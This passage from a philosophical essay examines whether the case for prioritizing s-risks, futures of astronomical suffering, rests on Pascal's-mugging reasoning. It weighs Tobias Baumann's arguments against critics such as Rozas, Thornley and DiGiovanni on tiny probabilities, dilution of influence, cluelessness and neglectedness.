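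Natural disasters often have heavy tails too, and Baumann thinks it is right to focus on severe ones. But he notes that people don't seem to focus on the most extreme conceivable ones, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. Murder is far worse than theft, but police forces spend only part of their resources on the worst crimes. Baumann concludes that common sense moderately supports a focus on worst cases. This argument is weak, however, since people may neglect extreme disasters simply because they are hard to imagine.

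He then considers whether future suffering is different. Most futures may contain only a tiny fraction of the suffering that is physically possible, so some could be vastly worse. Researchers have also described ways extreme suffering could arise, such as powerful agents threatening to cause it. But Baumann thinks threats on that scale are very unlikely to materialize, and points out that people can also tell detailed stories about a third world war.

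Today's suffering doesn't clearly support EODH either. People often call factory farming by far the largest source of suffering, but industrial fishing and insect farming may be comparable. Baumann recognizes that this example compares sources of suffering within one world, whereas EODH compares possible futures. He recommends spending a significant fraction of resources on worst cases and the rest on other outcomes.

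### Wagers on a large, bad or tractable world

Baumann's *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering*, published on 31 January 2020, had already discussed how to act when our efforts would have much more impact if one hypothesis were true than if another were. A wager here means acting as if the high-impact hypothesis were true, even though it may not be the most likely one.

Baumann considers three kinds of wager. We might bet that the world is large, for example because humanity will settle space or very small digital minds can be conscious. We might bet that it is bad, because future powers will fight or threaten one another. Or we might bet that it is tractable, meaning people today can do a lot to reduce future suffering. Some of these bets conflict. A totalitarian future might contain more suffering, but people who want to reduce suffering would probably have more influence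 in a democracy.

Baumann thinks such wagers justify only moderate changes in what we do, and warns that thinking often about a hypothesis can make it seem more probable than it is. If we accept a wager, he says, we should act as if the hypothesis is true without believing that it is. This avoids overestimating the probability, but the mugger's victim can follow the same advice by handing over his wallet while believing that the mugger is almost certainly lying.

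Baumann's earlier post *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a better reason for restraint. Suppose our best guess is that one project will help 10⁵⁰ beings and another will help 1,000. If there is a 10% chance that the smaller project would also help 10⁵⁰ beings, its expected impact is only about ten times lower. Campaigning for farmed animals, for instance, might affect how future societies treat artificial minds. This reply works only if the ordinary project has a substantial probability of astronomical effects. If that probability were one in ten billion, the larger project would still be about ten billion times better.

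### A fat tail can be wide

Magnus Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* that the worst 1% of futures may have little in common, even if they contain most expected suffering. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme cases account for an unusually large part of the total. For example, the richest 1% of people in the United States owned 35% of all wealth in 2007, but this group included about three million people who had become rich in many different industries.

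Word frequencies are even more unequal. In the Brown Corpus, a large collection of American English texts, 135 words make up half of the text. These are only 0.27% of the vocabulary, but a programme to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would not be narrow. Vinding concludes that someone can accept a fat tail without betting on a few specific scenarios. A broader strategy might prevent more suffering in total, especially if we don't know which scenarios are worst. Baumann accepts this point in a footnote that credits Vinding.

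Vinding's argument weakens the objection that s-risk advocates rely entirely on one far-fetched scenario, but it doesn't show how probable the worst futures are as a group.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* argues that humanity might cause astronomical suffering, but might also prevent other civilizations from causing it. Reducing the risk of human extinction could then do harm in the first case and help in the second, while better values and more cooperation would probably help in both. The second case depends on encounters with extraterrestrial civilizations, so it is at least as open to the charge of speculation as the first.

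### How much Baumann concedes

In his October 2020 article, Baumann admits that only "a fine line" separates respect for expected values from the thinking that the mugger exploits. A footnote to that sentence suggests that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics might make the worst cases feel more real, since some very bad outcomes would actually happen in some branches. This may help people take a small risk seriously, but it doesn't make the risk larger. If we weight each branch by its share of reality, a tiny branch counts no more than an equally tiny probability.

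Baumann ends by endorsing moderate versions of all three premises, but not strong ones. He thinks further work on s-risks is valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". In 2017 he had said that people who want to help others as effectively as possible should consider s-risks a top priority.

Part of this moderation answers the objection, because a fanatic would put all resources into preventing the worst outcomes, however improbable they became, whereas Baumann would leave substantial resources for other work. His main reason is the factual claim that expected suffering may be spread over many futures, including fairly ordinary ones. He can accept this without abandoning expected value. Someone who maximizes expected value might also divide resources if the best opportunities in each area run out as more people take them up.

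But when Baumann writes of a "fine line", he concedes that expected value isn't always a safe guide. If it were, nobody could fall victim to Pascalian reasoning by following it correctly. He doesn't say at what probability he would stop following it, or what he would use instead. He hardly needs to if suffering follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 2 or 3, because almost all expected suffering then lies in futures more likely than one in a million. With the Pareto distribution in the table, more than a quarter lies in less likely futures, and he would need a rule for deciding whether to count it.

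## 2022 to 2026: the book, tractability, neglectedness and the critics

In 2022 Baumann turned the case into a short book, *Avoiding the Worst*. Part II has a chapter on each of the three premises of his 2020 article and another on cognitive biases. Elsewhere, Baumann has discussed people's habit of rounding small probabilities down to zero, so that a 1% risk feels impossible. But he gives this bias little weight. After the book came out, he said in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, that he doubts people are generally biased about small probabilities, since they also worry too much about some very unlikely catastrophes. He thinks their reluctance to look at suffering matters more.

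Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, reports that Baumann also assigns s-risks a probability of at least 0.001 in the book, a thousand times Lewis's one-in-a-million threshold. If the figure is right, the claim that s-risks have a minute probability is false.

Rozas reports no calculation behind the figure. It happens to equal what you get by giving each of Baumann's three 2017 assumptions a one-in-ten chance. The figure will seem modest to readers who find those assumptions plausible, but anyone who shares Thorstad's doubts will want evidence before accepting it.

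Baumann also separates s-risks that people can influence from those they can't, such as suffering in unreachable parts of the universe, and recommends working only on the first kind. The probability of s-risks that people can influence may be lower than the probability of s-risks overall.

### Does Baumann endorse fanaticism?

Rozas agrees with most of the book but objects that Baumann overlooks the problem of fanaticism. Rozas says Baumann endorses the fanatical view, which most people find very hard to accept, but Rozas admits that nobody yet has a good alternative.

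An argument that uses a probability of 0.001 doesn't need fanaticism, because a person who ignores everything below one in a million could accept it. Baumann also distanced himself from fanatical conclusions in the "fine line" passage of 2020 and again after the book. In December 2023, in Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, he said, "I would not think of S-risks as a Pascal's mugging", because a large-scale moral catastrophe doesn't seem far-fetched when factory farming already exists. He recommended "taking speculative scenarios sufficiently seriously but not getting too crazy over it". When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked whether such reasoning could make people fanatical, Baumann agreed there was a risk and spoke of striking a balance. He said that people helping farmed and wild animals today should carry on.

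So Rozas goes too far in calling Baumann a fanatic. But neither "balance" nor the earlier "fine line" is a rule, and Baumann still doesn't say at what probability he would stop relying on expected value.

Rozas suggests that people who reject fanaticism could define s-risks more broadly, as possible futures with "substantial amounts of suffering". This would presumably make the rise of industrial animal farming an s-risk that came true, which it isn't on Baumann's definition because the suffering wasn't astronomical. People could then work on similar catastrophes that are more likely and less severe. The broader definition removes the tiny probabilities, but it also removes much of the reason for putting s-risks ahead of other work, because the stakes are lower.

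Rozas also objects that Baumann counts total suffering, so a universe full of wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of mild discomfort, would qualify as an s-risk if there were enough such lives. This affects the 0.001 figure, because some of the probability of an s-risk may come from futures that hardly anyone would call a catastrophe.

### Larger stakes, smaller influence

Baumann has never claimed that s-risks are easy to prevent. In his 2020 article, he lists several obstacles: nobody can predict the far future well, later decisions will probably undo most of what people do now, and future decision-makers may be better placed to solve their own problems. In the 2021 paper on expected suffering, he adds that some futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there.

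Dilution is the obstacle most relevant to Pascal's mugging. If vast numbers of people shape the future, each has very little influence over it, and Baumann says one can argue that this "exactly cancels out the astronomical stakes". Suppose 10 billion people have equal influence over a small future in which 10 billion units of suffering are at stake. Each person accounts for one unit. If 10²⁰ people have equal influence over a large future with 10²⁰ units at stake, each person's share of the influence is 10⁻²⁰, and 10⁻²⁰ × 10²⁰ is again one unit. A person trying to reduce suffering would then have no reason to prefer working on the large future. This resembles the proposal that the chance of being able to affect 10ⁿ people is about 1 in 10ⁿ, but here the penalty has a reason, which is that more people share the influence.

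Baumann replies that the present generation is in an unusual position. If the future is long or large, almost everyone who ever lives will come after us. We can influence them but they can't influence us, so today's population is a bottleneck. He also mentions lock-in, in which some arrangement, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, becomes impossible to change. Later generations could not correct decisions made before a lock-in.

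Suppose the 10 billion people alive today jointly settle 1% of how the large future goes. Each person's share is then 10⁻¹², and the expected effect is 10⁻¹² × 10²⁰, or 100 million units, so the stakes are astronomical again. But if a share of influence means a chance of tipping the outcome, that chance is one in a trillion, a millionth of Lewis's threshold. The bottleneck answers the argument from dilution, but one can still suspect that enormous stakes are making up for a tiny probability. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Baumann accepts this trade. He says that if future beings outnumber present ones by a million or a billion to one, then in an expected value framework that outweighs the difficulty of knowing what to do. He understands why some people find this unsatisfactory, but thinks it is "objectively a good argument".

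Baumann has other answers that don't depend on the size of the future. One is to work on risk factors, which are conditions that make many different s-risks more likely, instead of on particular scenarios. According to Rozas, the book recommends improving political institutions, for instance by replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones to reduce the likelihood of conflict and instability. Baumann puts more weight on moral advocacy, because the values of future people will strongly influence the future. If they care about every sentient being, s-risks are less likely. He warns that advocacy could backfire by provoking conflict or spreading the wrong values, though Rozas considers this much less plausible than a good result.

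Baumann mainly favours building capacity, which means doing research and attracting people who will be better placed to act later. As evidence that people can improve the distant future, he cites Enlightenment philosophers who wrote about democracy and the rule of law, and early advocates for animals. These are good examples of foreseeable benefits, but we remember them because they succeeded. Baumann makes a similar point about Jesus, who probably seemed to his contemporaries like one preacher among many.

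Capacity building also delays finding out whether anything works. Someone campaigning for an animal welfare law learns whether it passes, but someone trying to prevent a disaster centuries away gets no such feedback. Baumann calls this a major problem for all longtermist work. He doubts that switching to short-term projects would solve it, because learning how to pass a law may not teach people much about how to reduce suffering in the long run.

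### A one-in-a-billion difference

At Baumann's figure of 0.001, a career that reduces the risk by a millionth of its value has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing an s-risk, which is a thousandth of Lewis's threshold.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that whether something is a Pascal's mugging depends only on the chance of making a difference. In the paper's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and a stranger offers to make it land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. People often defend AI safety against the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that a catastrophe is likely. Baumann's 2017 reply about s-risks has the same form. The Center for Reducing Suffering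 repeats it in *Non-Negligible*, which argues that s-risks are too probable to neglect but does not estimate how much anyone can reduce them.

Thornley thinks AI safety work passes the test anyway, because the outcome is still open and most people are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This strengthens the case for preventing s-risks that depend on decisions such leaders will soon make, but it adds little to the case for preventing s-risks from a dictatorship or a space settlement several centuries from now.

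A common reply is that a vote also has only a tiny chance of making a difference. If one vote has, say, a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national election, it falls below Lewis's threshold, yet few people would call voting a Pascal's mugging. A commenter on Thornley's post explains that if many small contributions add up to a substantial change in the probability of a catastrophe, it would be absurd for everyone to withhold theirs because each is small. Kosonen's asteroid defenders make the same mistake when each ignores a tiny chance of success.

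On this view, we should consider the effort as a whole. If a thousand people each reduce a 0.001 risk by a millionth of its value, together they reduce it by a thousandth, and their work has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an s-risk. A field that cut the risk by a tenth would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of preventing one, which is well within the range in which people take ordinary precautions.

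The comparison holds only if the contributions add up. Voters know how ballots turn into a result and which candidate each ballot helps. Engineers who make aircraft safer can check their work against a record of failures. But even a thousand researchers contribute nothing if they study a scenario that never happens or promote a policy that has no effect. The millionth in the example could mean that each person makes a small, fairly dependable contribution, as in engineering. Or it could mean that the whole programme has a minute chance of working, in which case adding people doesn't help much and the argument still depends on the size of the stakes. Improving politics and spreading concern for animals look more like the engineering case, because both have worked before on a smaller scale.

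### Not knowing whether the effects are good

All these calculations assume that the work helps. Baumann acknowledges several ways it could do harm. Studying artificial sentience might make it easier to create, a campaign might provoke a backlash, and research might give ideas to malicious people. If a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing an s-risk and almost the same chance of causing one, it reduces the overall probability of an s-risk by far less than one in a billion.

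*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) presents the most thorough recent argument that we can't tell whether the net effect is good or bad. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give that action a higher expected value. If we understand the consequences only in very coarse terms, we have no such reason in either direction. DiGiovanni thinks our understanding of any action's total consequences is that coarse, partly because some important possibilities have not occurred to anyone. It follows that impartial concern for everyone's welfare gives us no grounds to prefer any action to any other.

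DiGiovanni argues that being unable to tell whether an action's unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. On this view, we should represent an action's expected value as a range instead of a single number, and for large-scale altruism the range will include both good and bad values. DiGiovanni also argues that appealing to lock-in doesn't help, because we can't control our influence on it precisely or compare outcomes that we picture only vaguely, and that leaving the problem to better-informed successors fails for similar reasons.

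This objection applies even if s-risks are likely and one person's influence is large, so it is much broader than the Pascal's mugging objection. It also applies to every other cause that people justify by its total effects, so it doesn't show that another such cause is better. However, DiGiovanni notes that a person who sets aside the effects they are clueless about should arguably work on near-term problems, which would count against a focus on s-risks.

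Baumann's colleague Magnus Vinding had addressed a simpler version of this worry in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* (2022). He points out that a chess player can't foresee how a game will go but still knows not to lose pieces without good reason. To reduce suffering, he proposes three strategies that should help in many different futures: building a movement, promoting concern for suffering, and promoting cooperation. But chess players know the rules and have the results of many earlier games. DiGiovanni accepts intuitive judgements when people, like chess players, understand the mechanisms and have a record of success in similar cases, but denies that impartial altruists meet either condition.

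Vinding returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, an entry in an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Vinding (2026) rejects the rule that one option is better only if every reasonable probability estimate favours it. Suppose the estimates of a project's value run from −1 to 9, and doing nothing is worth 0. Because the lowest estimate is negative, the rule ranks neither option above the other. If that estimate rose to just above zero, the rule would suddenly favour the project completely.

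Vinding would let the strength of the preference vary by degrees. One example formula divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The project's midpoint is 4 and its half-width is 5, so it scores 0.8. As its lowest estimate rises from −1 to 0, the score rises gradually to 1.

Adding the same background events to two options can reverse their ranking under the formula, even if the events have nothing to do with the choice. Suppose option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 on four probability estimates, and option B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A has the higher midpoint, 0 against −1. Now add background events worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both. A's midpoint falls to −1 and B's rises to 0. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, considers this a serious flaw. Vinding replies that the reversal may be legitimate, and that other graded rules might avoid it.

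DiGiovanni, who was also a judge, objects more directly, seeing no reason to think that for real projects the good end of the range lies further from zero than the bad end. Vinding thinks the arguments for capacity building are stronger than those against it, and adds that one of its main benefits is being able to respond to considerations nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni answers that unintended effects could still dominate. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Vinding's essay shared second place among 76 entries, but that the winning essays had not significantly changed the judges' minds.

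Vinding shows that we can still draw some conclusions when estimates vary widely, but it takes much more argument to show that s-risks should be a priority. To make a verdict easier, Vinding suggests comparing the best-supported strategy with the one that seems worst. However, someone choosing between s-risk research and help for farmed animals has good arguments for both, and a graded rule may barely separate them.

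Vinding has also considered what to do if DiGiovanni is right. In an essay on reducing suffering under long-term cluelessness, he suggests giving some weight, perhaps 5%, to a moral view that counts only consequences we can realistically assess. A view that counts all consequences would give us no guidance, so we would act on the restricted one. In one of his simple models, 99% of the value we can influence then lies within the next 700 years. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he adds that a compassionate person would save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive rather than 10, whatever the long-term effects. Both arguments support continuing to reduce suffering, but they don't favour s-risks in particular, because neither relies on the astronomical stakes that were supposed to make s-risks a priority.

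### How much it matters that few people work on s-risks

Rozas reports that Baumann considers current efforts very valuable despite these difficulties, because they are pioneering work in a highly neglected area. In the Sentientism interview, Baumann cites himself as evidence of the neglect, since he wrote the first book on the subject despite being "just a random guy on the internet".

Neglect can raise the chance of making a difference, since the first people to study a problem usually find the easiest improvements. If each doubling of the number of researchers reduces the risk by the same amount, an additional person in a field of 50 achieves about a hundred times as much as one in a field of 5,000. If the one-in-a-billion figure described the larger field, the figure for the smaller one would be one in ten million, which is still only a tenth of Lewis's threshold.

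Baumann himself gives reasons not to rely too heavily on neglectedness. Work on wild animals and invertebrates is also highly neglected, so neglectedness alone doesn't set s-risks apart. He also allows that people may have good reasons to stay away from s-risks, which might be very unlikely or impossible to do anything about. In that case, the small size of the field would be a sensible response rather than an opportunity.

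Future effort also affects how neglected the problem is. If 50 people work on it now but 5,000 will do so before it is too late, it is less neglected than it looks today, unless early work achieves something that later work can't. Baumann distinguishes outcomes that would be bad for everyone, which future people will have their own reasons to prevent, from outcomes that would trouble only the minority who care strongly about animals or artificial minds. Neglect is most likely to last in the second case, where people who want to prevent an s-risk can also expect the least help from future people.
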